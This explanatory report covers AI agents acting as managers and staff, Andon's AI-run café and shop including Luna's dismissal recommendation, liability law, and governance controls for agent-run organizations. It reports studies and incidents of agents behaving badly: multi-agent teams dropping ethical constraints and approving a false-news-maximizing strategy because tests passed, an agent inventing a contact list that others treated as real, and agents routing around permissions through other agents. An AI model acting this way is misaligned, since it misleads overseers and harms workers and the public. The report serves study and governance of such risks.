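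Andon's café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April, has a similar arrangement. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, hires the staff and manages the stock, while human baristas make the coffee. The café took in a little over $5,700 in its first weeks and had less than $5,000 left of its budget of about $21,000, according to AP's *The barista is human* (2026). Some of the spending presumably went on one-off opening costs. According to The Hustle, Mona has mostly coped with European regulations and staffing.

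Mona did worse at ordering food. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account of Mona buying 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas could easily recognize a bad order, but only after it had arrived, and they put the strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers that they called the "Hall of Shame".

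### Who dismissed the employee?

On 14 August 2026, Andon announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee for repeated lateness. *Time* reported the story exclusively in Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026). In a post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that "an AI boss has fired a human employee". The details make the decision look much less like Luna's own. Some of these details come from TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized an article in The Decoder.

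| Step | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Luna's staff handbook set a formal warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal if the lateness continued | Luna |
| Lateness | The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna formally recorded six of these and let the other 11 pass | Luna, mostly by doing nothing |
| Prompt | Andon asked Luna to look up its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit | Andon |
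| Recommendation | Luna recommended parting ways | Luna, in answer to Andon's question |
| Review | People at Andon considered the recommendation and accepted it | Andon |
| Dismissal | Luna thought a conversation would be best, and a person carried out the dismissal | Andon, on Luna's advice |

Luna wrote the handbook six days before hiring and then lost track of it. A language model works from the text in its current input, so an agent has to look up anything older in its stored notes. If nothing prompts it to look, the rule has no effect on what it does. Andon described this as typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions but struggle to retain knowledge over long periods and to act unprompted.

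The rule should have applied months earlier. The employee was on time for only six of 23 shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. That might have been enough for a formal warning, depending on how close together the shifts were. Once, when working alone, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed also reports that the employee left the shop floor without permission and bought snacks with the company card. Andon co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner.

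Accounts differ on what Luna told the employee in the meantime. The Next Web reports that it issued progressively stronger warnings and arranged extra training. According to LobsterBlog, it answered "no worries" all 27 times that anyone on the staff was late. A dismissed employee could use those replies to challenge the dismissal, because the handbook covered only unexcused lateness and a manager who replies "no worries" seems to be excusing it. If the 27 occasions include this employee's 17, colleagues were also late about ten times and kept their jobs. An employment tribunal would want to see the messages before deciding whether the dismissal was fair.

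Andon's prompt is the step that most weakens the claim that an AI fired someone. Andon's policy was to step in only if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Andon stepped in here even though Luna had made no decision. It chose the moment, pointed Luna to the rules and asked whether the employee was "still a good fit", which hinted at an answer because people rarely ask that when there is no problem. Andon openly wrote that Luna "needed a nudge from us", as Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026) reported.

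Luna still contributed to the dismissal by recommending it. It could have proposed a final warning instead, and Andon said it hadn't been sure a current model would recommend dismissal. But a recommendation has no effect until someone with authority accepts it. Andon was the legal employer, and it raised the question, reviewed Luna's answer and carried it out, so Andon, rather than Luna, owes the employee an explanation.

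The review is harder to judge. Petersson said the company would have stopped an illegal or unethical decision and didn't think this was one, because the policy was clear. That is a lower standard than asking whether dismissal was the best choice. A reviewer who blocks only illegal or unethical decisions will let through many that are harsh or mistaken, and an employee may be dismissed without anyone having thought it was right. The Amsterdam court that examined Uber's reviewers would also have asked whether anyone heard the employee's side.

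Outsiders can reconstruct this dismissal far better than Uber's drivers could reconstruct theirs, because Andon published a detailed account. But reports disagree about which model made the recommendation, with The Next Web naming Claude Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed naming Claude Opus 4.8. Andon may have switched models, but an auditor would need to know which one to rerun the decision with.

The remaining workers had mixed feelings. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under a manager he called "a damn near non-entity". He said the dismissed colleague had been unreliable, and he worried more about Luna's failure to make money. According to Ynetnews, *Time* quoted staff who found working for an AI "nauseating and disgusting". A person can resent having a machine for a boss and still enjoy how easy the job is.

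Luna still appeared to be managing the shop in December 2026, when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* described it as the manager and included an interview with it.

### Teams that behaved worse than one agent

Andon's shops use more than one agent. Fortune describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with others under it for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams built on some Claude models got better business results than single agents but behaved worse, even though each member of a team could catch the others' mistakes.

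The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to an "AI organization", a group of agents with different roles and a common goal. Both used the same model. Ten tasks asked a consultancy for a business proposal, and each was based on a real case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one, a regional bank wants to grow and increase its profits. The lender Countrywide had pursued a similar aim by making discriminatory loans, which led to a $335 million settlement. The consultancy's agents had jobs such as research director, cost specialist or web-search intern, and communicated by email.

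The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among programmers who approved one another's code. The first was to build a system that recommends 50 news articles to get as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to attract more views. The second was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so missing cases saved money.

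Each result received a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1. Other language models scored the consultancy's proposals, and the ethics score measured how closely a proposal followed the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow. For the software, the business scores were based on article views and treatment costs, and the ethics scores on the share of false articles or missed sepsis cases. The table shows how far the organizations' average scores were above or below a single agent's, for Claude Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5.

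| Type of task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, the ethics gap between single agents and organizations was very large in the consultancy tasks. Part of it came from refusals, because a single agent sometimes declined to write the proposal, which earned a perfect ethics score and a poor business score. Organizations refused less often, because when one agent wouldn't take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Without the refusals, 78% of the gap remained.

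A language model may be a poor judge of ethics, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out. The raters gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the organizations' proposals 0.38. The corresponding scores from the language model were 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was somewhat smaller in the human ratings, but still large.

### How the concern got lost

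Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two main reasons for the difference. The first was the division of labor. A single agent saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics of its proposal. In an organization, an agent that only had to produce financial projections or search the web did so without asking what they were for. Constraints that the manager left out of the instructions for a subtask were usually lost. In the news task, most single agents added fixed safeguards against false stories, such as filters for sensational headlines, while most teams relied on a language model's predictions alone.

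The same thing could easily happen at the depot. Suppose head office tells a lead agent to reduce costs without cutting any courier's usual hours by more than a third. The lead agent asks a second agent for a forecast and a third for the cheapest roster that covers it, but doesn't mention the limit. The third agent does what it was asked, and a courier loses all her hours for the week. Thompson's problem of many hands then arises among the agents, although a person at head office chose to state the limit in a prompt rather than enforce it separately.

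The other reason was that agents who noticed a problem failed to stop it. In the consultancy, agents raised ethical concerns by email, but colleagues busy with their own subtasks ignored the concerns and then left them out of later messages. In one run with a software team, a programmer devised a strategy that maximized false stories and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the new strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers on the software teams tended to run the existing tests and sign off if the tests passed. Elish and Green worried that a human signature could make a bad system look supervised, and an agent's approval can do the same.

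Shen and colleagues tried simple review steps, but these didn't close the gap. They also built 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different reporting lines, and found that the structure made little difference.

A better model helped much more, at least on some tasks. With Opus 4.5, the gap between teams and single agents almost vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, both improved by about the same amount, so the gap remained. A company that upgrades its model therefore can't assume that its team of agents will behave as well as the model does alone.

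The result also depends on who made the model. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap between single agents and organizations, but OpenAI's models mostly did not. With GPT-4.1, both scored low on ethics. When the researchers graded OpenAI's models by the company's own published principles instead of Anthropic's, single agents and organizations differed in only some of the scenarios. In organizations built on GPT-5-mini, the agents often couldn't even send emails in the right format.

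Shen and colleagues claim only that in some realistic cases a model behaves well alone and badly in a team, and their evidence supports that. It doesn't show how common such cases are. They chose scenarios in which misconduct brings an advantage, which isn't true of most of a depot's decisions. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may do better or may find subtler ways to meet a target. Even so, testing is easy enough that a company planning to use a team of agents should test them as a team.

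### One shop and one dismissal

Andon's trials are good at revealing kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, such as a manager losing its own handbook. They provide very little evidence of how often an agent would make a serious mistake. Luna has made one known dismissal, and even if it was fair, the next could be unfair. Even if an agent made 100 dismissals and all were fair, the true rate of unfair ones could plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, an employer that dismissed 2,000 people a year would dismiss about 60 unfairly.

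The trials also lack a comparison. Nobody ran a similar boutique nearby with a human manager and the same $100,000, so it is hard to say how much of the loss was Luna's fault. According to Luna's own post, some customers came because an AI ran the shop, an advantage an ordinary shop wouldn't have.

The people overseeing the agent matter most. Andon's staff knew that reporters and researchers would examine what they did, and they had time to think about a single employee. A retail chain with 500 agents wouldn't have that publicity or time. Andon exists to find agents' faults and has no plans to open a chain, so it had good reason to notice that Luna was ignoring its own rules. A company that bought an agent to save money on managers would have less reason to look for such problems.

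One lenient agent can't show that AI managers in general will be lenient. Petersson thinks this case offers no sign that they would be harsher than people, but he warned that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the *Time* article. Luna's main fault as a manager was that it was too lax, which cost the shop money but mostly suited the staff. A more determined agent with the same profit target might apply the handbook as soon as it was allowed to, without being prompted.

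The trials have barely tested who is liable when an agent does serious harm. Andon employs the staff, holds the lease and accepts the losses, so anyone with a complaint about Luna knows which company to sue.

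## Who is legally liable for what an AI agent decides?

The law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person, so anyone it harms has to bring a claim against a person or company behind it. Usually that is the company that deployed the agent, but it may also be the supplier that built it. Managers are rarely liable for their company's acts unless they personally took part in them.

The depot's owner would therefore be the natural defendant for anything its roster agent does. Proving a case against the owner is harder, because the requirements vary by area of law and some assume that a human made the decision.

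### A contract nobody meant to make

Suppose the depot runs short of vans and its agent orders ten from a rental firm at double the usual price. If head office refuses to pay, the rental firm has to prove that a contract exists and binds the depot. In most of the United States, the depot can't escape the contract just because none of its staff knew about the order. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every state has adopted, allows software to form a contract without any person being aware of it.

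The depot might reply that the agent had no permission to pay so much. If a human employee had placed the order, the rental firm could rely on apparent authority, which binds a company if its own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the employee could make the deal. Courts can apply the same idea to software, although US agency law, the law on acting for others, formally treats a program as a tool. The depot's position would be weak if it had paid for the agent's earlier orders, but stronger if the price was so high that the rental firm must have suspected a mistake. Keeping the vans would also hurt its case. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that US law may treat a company as having authorized an act if it knowingly accepts the benefits.

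An agent's autonomy causes more trouble when the dispute depends on what someone knew. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that the seller had known about the mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for the seller in 2020. It considered what the seller's programmer knew when he wrote the program, because the program only did what he had written. Nobody writes an AI agent's decisions in advance like that, so a court would have to examine somebody else's knowledge, perhaps that of the person who wrote the agent's instructions.

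Contract law offers little to people who aren't party to the contract, as Access Partnership, a consultancy, notes in its summary of a Singapore government paper on liability for AI agents. It may not help the courier with the empty roster either. If her contract guarantees no hours, a week without shifts doesn't breach it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and harmed them by failing to take reasonable care. Jake Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence, after a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave him wrong advice.

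Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page that said they couldn't apply after they had travelled. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, applied for a partial refund, and didn't get one.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a case before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called that "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

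The case is famous mainly for Air Canada's argument. In a message to colleagues titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers found a lack of reasonable care largely because the airline couldn't explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. A company with thorough test records might defend itself better, though blaming the software probably wouldn't help much. An Australian court ordered the travel site Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in penalties over misleading claims tied to its hotel-ranking algorithm, according to Astris Law's *AI Agent Liability*.

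Rivers could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy. Negligence is harder to prove when an agent makes a judgement. If the depot's agent sends a courier down an icy road and she crashes, she has to show that a careful company would have foreseen the danger and prevented it. The law firm Thomson Geer points out that many agents behave differently when given similar inputs, which makes it harder to establish what was foreseeable. The depot could say that it had tested 1,000 winter routes without a problem. The courier would do better to argue, as Königs might, that it was careless to use such an unpredictable system for winter routes at all.

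Negligence law in many countries also gives limited protection against purely financial losses. Moffatt could recover such a loss because he had relied on a statement the airline made, but the depot's agent made no promise to the courier before it took away her shifts.

### If a human dispatcher had done it

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful. If a human dispatcher sent a van the wrong way down a one-way street and it hit a cyclist, the cyclist could hold the depot liable by proving that the dispatcher was negligent and that the negligence was connected with the job.

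If an agent gave the same instruction, there would be no employee involved and, strictly speaking, nobody would have committed a wrong. The cyclist would have to show that the depot was at fault in how it chose, tested or supervised the agent. The company might therefore become harder to sue by replacing a dispatcher with software. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one, and that courts should judge the agent's behaviour by objective standards rather than look for its intentions.

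### Mobley v. Workday

Part of US discrimination law already doesn't require intent. An employer can be liable for "disparate impact" if a hiring practice disadvantages a protected group, such as older workers, and the employer can't justify it. The claimant has to identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination. Workday replied that it only supplied software and that anti-discrimination laws didn't cover it.

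Judge Rita Lin let the main claims against Workday, a software supplier, proceed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) relies on the discrimination laws' definition of an employer, which includes "any agent" of an employer. The agent here is Workday, not its software. Lin reasoned that a supplier can be an employer's agent if the employer hands over to it a traditional function such as rejecting candidates. A company that sells spreadsheets isn't an agent, even if an employer uses its spreadsheet to filter out all applicants over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

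Lin also described a supplier whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. An employer that didn't know couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the supplier weren't liable either, nobody would be. That would be a responsibility gap like the one Matthias described, except that a person would have caused it on purpose. Lin dismissed the claims that Workday itself had discriminated intentionally, because knowing about a tool's effects isn't the same as intending them.

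In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so they could join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In 2026 she confirmed that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. That June, she ruled that Workday can be directly liable under California law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July she refused to allow an immediate appeal of the age ruling.

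Proving bias has become the harder problem. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in June 2026 a judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege. Vendors may therefore be able to withhold the best evidence of how their tools affect different groups.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age claim and to refuse a class action that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that hadn't. Finding both outcomes in both groups proves little, because most job applications end in rejection or silence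 anyway. Workday's point would be strong if it compared rates of rejection.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and the rulings so far mostly concern which claims can go ahead.

### What the American states have added

Several states have adopted their own rules. These matter more since President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact cases low priority. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and has required them to tell workers when they use AI in these decisions. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. Colorado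 passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed its start in 2025.

Some states have also restricted defences like Air Canada's. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. California's Assembly Bill 316 applies more widely, stopping anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Jones Walker describes such a statute as narrow, because it doesn't create strict liability and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

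None of these laws gives the courier a right to a sensible roster. She could use the discrimination rules if the agent took more shifts from women than from men, but not if its mistakes affected everyone equally.

### Europe's AI Act and the depot's roster

The EU's AI Act sets rules for how companies handle certain AI systems before anyone is harmed. Annex III lists high-risk systems, including those that recruit people, make decisions about promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate workers.

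The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) aren't binding, but their employment examples are very close to the depot's case. The guidelines count a logistics company's shift scheduler as high-risk if it ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts and ratings and gives the highest scorers the best shifts. They also count ride-hailing software that adjusts each driver's pay by ratings and speed. They don't count as high-risk a system that tracks parcels and alerts an employee to problems, or one that suggests busy areas to couriers who can ignore the advice without penalty. The depot's agent would almost certainly be high-risk, because it uses each courier's lateness to decide who works.

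Having a manager approve the roster wouldn't change this. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a person makes the final choice.

Suppliers of high-risk systems have to design them so that people can override the output and stop the system, and can stay alert to automation bias. Deployers have duties of their own under Article 26, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest amendments. They must:

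- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months;
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using it at work.

Under Article 25, a company that builds its own roster agent from a general-purpose model may unexpectedly become the agent's legal provider. This happens if a deployer changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk, and the deployer then takes on the heavier duties of a supplier. The original supplier normally has to help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A depot could therefore be responsible for documenting a model it cannot inspect.

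These duties were due to apply to employment systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments that summer postponed them until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act relies on regulators and fines rather than compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

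### When the agent is a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for damage caused by defective products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

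Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can take into account the product's ability to keep learning after its release. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

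All this could help a courier whom an agent sends down an unsafe road, but not the courier who lost her shifts, because the directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to property or personal data. Lost wages count only if they result from one of these.

The directive mostly applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain. Insure Your Agent, a website about insurance for AI agents, says deployers also face this no-fault liability. That seems overstated, because a company that only uses an agent isn't its manufacturer, though it may legally become the manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent.

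### A company with nobody in charge

Each of these claims requires a defendant, and so far the depot has had an owner. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that existing US law may already allow a company with no owner. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write almost any management rules into an operating agreement.

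A founder sets up an LLC as its only member, signs an operating agreement that requires the LLC to do whatever a particular program decides, and then leaves without naming a successor. The program still isn't a legal person, but it controls one that can own property, sign contracts and sue. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, which is 90 days under one model law. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, or that two LLCs could be each other's members.

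This arrangement goes further than Andon Market, where a company employs the staff and bears the losses. It might also get around laws in Idaho and Utah that deny legal personhood to AI, since the legal person is the LLC, not the AI. A 2025 Ohio bill would address the arrangement more directly by banning AI from serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, agreed that this could work and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that software could control most types of company in most countries. He thought such companies would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller to punish is the greatest advantage. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. If one state tightened its rules, these companies could move to another that wanted the registration fees.

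In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), the lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's reading of the law. He argued that legislatures didn't intend to let software run a company without people, and that courts wouldn't accept it. Bayern replied that courts generally respect the wording of these laws and the wishes of a company's founder. Courts don't seem to have settled the question.

LoPucki's warning has a different weakness, which is that software can commit fraud without a registered company, and registration gives the authorities an address to visit and a bank account to freeze. He would answer that a company provides a respectable identity, which makes it easier to trade and to hide that nobody is in charge. Both points seem right, but a more ordinary danger is that the company may have too little money to pay damages. If a memberless delivery company with £5,000 in the bank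 owes an injured cyclist £200,000, the cyclist can win in court and still be £195,000 short. Human owners also use nearly empty companies to avoid paying, but courts can sometimes make those owners pay. A memberless company has no owners, so the cyclist would have to pursue the founder for setting it up carelessly, or the supplier for a defective product.

### Should deployers pay even when they were careful?

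*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) notes that scholars increasingly question whether law designed around human decisions and predictable causes works for AI. Some want strict liability for deployers, who would pay for harm even when they weren't at fault.

If deployers were strictly liable, claimants would no longer have to work out what a careful company would have done with a system that nobody fully understands. The deployer also profits from the agent, chooses what it does and can buy insurance. Companies respond to the threat of financial penalties, but AI agents may not. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of controlling a human agent, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

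Economists also argue that strict liability can deter a company from using an agent that causes more harm than it saves, where negligence law might not. Suppose an agent saves a company £60,000 a year compared with a human dispatcher, but causes 20 accidents a year that the dispatcher would have avoided. Each accident costs other people £5,000, so the total harm is £100,000. Preventing the accidents would cost £150,000, so a court might decide that the company acted reasonably in not preventing them. Under negligence law, the company would then keep its £60,000 and the victims would bear the £100,000. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay the £100,000, leaving it £40,000 a year worse off with the agent, so it would keep the dispatcher.

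The same reasoning can work against strict liability. If the company had to pay for all of the agent's accidents but only the dispatcher's careless ones, it might keep the dispatcher even if the agent caused fewer accidents. Deployers also can't repair a faulty model. In theory they could recover the money from the supplier by contract, but a small depot has little power to negotiate such terms with a large AI company.

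Strict liability is also a poor fit for many coordination decisions. When the depot has too little work for everyone, some couriers will lose shifts under any roster, and removing the need to prove carelessness doesn't show which of them the company wronged. The case for strict liability is much stronger for physical injury and property damage, where the harm is clear whoever was at fault, especially if the company would have been liable for the same act by a human employee. For rosters, it would be more useful to make the company prove that it acted properly, since it has the records.

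In 2020, the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury. Operators of other AI could have escaped liability by proving that they had taken due care. The plan also made insurance compulsory for high-risk systems. Without insurance, strict liability would be worth very little against a company with £5,000 in the bank. The Commission didn't adopt the plan.

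## Which controls could keep an agent-run organization accountable?

Liability rules give a company a reason to avoid harm but don't specify how, and the courier with the empty week may have no legal claim. Whether she gets an answer depends mainly on how the company sets up its agents and who can correct them. Most available controls are older than AI, and each relies on assumptions about people or simpler software that may not hold for agents. The table applies nine of these controls to the depot.

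| Control | How it works in the depot | Failure it addresses | What may break with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The head of scheduling answers for the roster agent | Everyone can point to somebody else | One person may own hundreds of agents |
| Least necessary permissions | The agent can move shifts but can't edit rules | An agent acts outside its job | Nobody can list everything an open-ended task requires |
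| Separate proposing and approving | The agent proposes a change and someone else accepts it | One mistake takes effect directly | Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes |
| Hard limits outside the agent's reach | Separate software blocks large cuts in a courier's hours | Extreme decisions | A goal such as "treat couriers fairly" has no number to enforce |
| Stop control with a rehearsed fallback | Staff halt the agent and work from last week's roster | A fault that keeps spreading | Agents act faster than people notice, and may have started other agents |
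| Reversible actions by default | A moved shift stays provisional for a few hours | Mistakes that nobody foresaw | Later decisions quickly build on the first one |
| Sampled and risk-targeted review | A manager checks large cuts and some random changes | Mistakes that no limit catches | Agents produce more decisions than people can read |
| Independent audit | An outsider tests the records, limits and results | A company that only checks itself | The model or its instructions may change after the test |
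| Appeal to a person with power | The courier reaches a manager who can restore her shift | A wrong decision that looks right in the data | Appeals may arrive faster than people can hear them |

Three documents from 2026 try to adapt such controls to agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from a Singapore government agency, with case studies from companies. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it the first of its kind. In August, Reid and colleagues catalogued how interacting agents fail and which controls might help, but did not prescribe any. In September, three researchers at the bank Santander proposed ARIA, an architecture for banks that use many agents, in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026).

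### Owners and permissions

McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* makes whoever uses an agent responsible for its output, and whoever builds or tunes the agent responsible for its accuracy and safeguards. McKinsey expects the two roles to merge as agents take over more of the work. In the depot, the head of scheduling would then have both responsibilities.

The same article describes a hypothetical manager who directs hundreds of agents with a small human team. A manager with 300 agents and a 40-hour week would have eight minutes a week for each, which is too little to understand what any of them is doing. A company that names owners for its agents should also limit how many each person can own.

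IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique identity, issued from a central register and tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. The register should always name a person, because a supervising agent can't suffer consequences and naming a department brings back the problem of many hands.

IMDA gives better advice on permissions. It says people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, and a company should remove a dangerous tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. A case study in the framework describes looser controls at Stability Solutions, a blockchain company that runs 26 agents across almost all its functions. When the company built an agent to answer outsiders' questions, it let its internal agents choose what information the new one would receive. Employees vet the questions, but the limit on what information the agent gets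 depends on other agents' judgement.

An agent can also get around its permissions by asking another agent for help. Suppose the roster agent can't read medical notes, but asks the personnel agent, which can, why a courier is often late. Language models tend to treat such a request as legitimate, so Reid and colleagues suggest rechecking authority at every sensitive step and giving each helper narrower permissions than the agent that called it.

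They also recommend that agents pass work to one another using structured forms instead of free text. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, constraints disappeared when a lead agent left them out of its instructions. A form with a required field for "maximum hours a courier may lose" would make that omission visible. It wouldn't help with a constraint nobody had thought to include.

### Can one agent check another?

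Companies often require one employee to approve what another proposes, because the second may notice what the first missed. Having one AI agent check another may provide much less protection, because both may make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

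Using models from different companies should help, but one case suggests that it isn't enough. In AI Village, a public experiment, agents built on several companies' models share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet found no list and created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

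An approving agent needs evidence from records that the proposing agent could not have written. In the depot, the approving agent should check a claim about a late delivery against the scanner data, and a claim about a closed road against the council's notices. Ordinary software can do the simplest checks, such as adding up hours, without being prone to miss the same errors as a language model. A person should approve the few changes that could seriously harm someone.

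### When every agent follows its rules

Even perfect compliance by each agent may not be enough to keep an organization accountable. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues use an example from lending to prove that an organization can break a rule about its overall results while every component passes its own checks.

Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has shorter credit histories, so the lender's estimates for that group are less certain. The lender subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

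score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

Suppose the caution is 0.5 and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. Two applicants both have an estimated creditworthiness of 0.7. The one with a long credit history has an uncertainty of 0.3, scores 0.55 and gets the loan. The other has an uncertainty of 0.65, scores 0.375 and doesn't. The local check tests only whether applicants with the same score get the same decision. The lender passes it every time, yet approves fewer people from the second group.

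The proof is sound, but it would work just as well with a single lending program. It shows that a check on consistency can't detect a disparity between groups, which is true of human lenders too. A better example of a problem caused by having many agents would be a depot with one agent for each weekday. If each agent may take one shift a week from any courier, all five can follow the rule and still leave the same courier with no shifts.

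The researchers also simulated 200 lending programs. Over 400 rounds, the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, and no program failed its local check. In a second version, a monitor tracked the overall gap. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the system restricted a tenth of the programs and corrected for the excess. The gap then stayed at about 5.2 points.

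These programs were simple formulas, not language models, and the gap widened largely because the researchers had set them to become more cautious over time. The monitor also received the exact size of the gap without delay. A real lender may not know which group an applicant belongs to, and would lose some good business whenever it restricted a program by mistake. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge these limits and don't claim that the result would apply to a bank.

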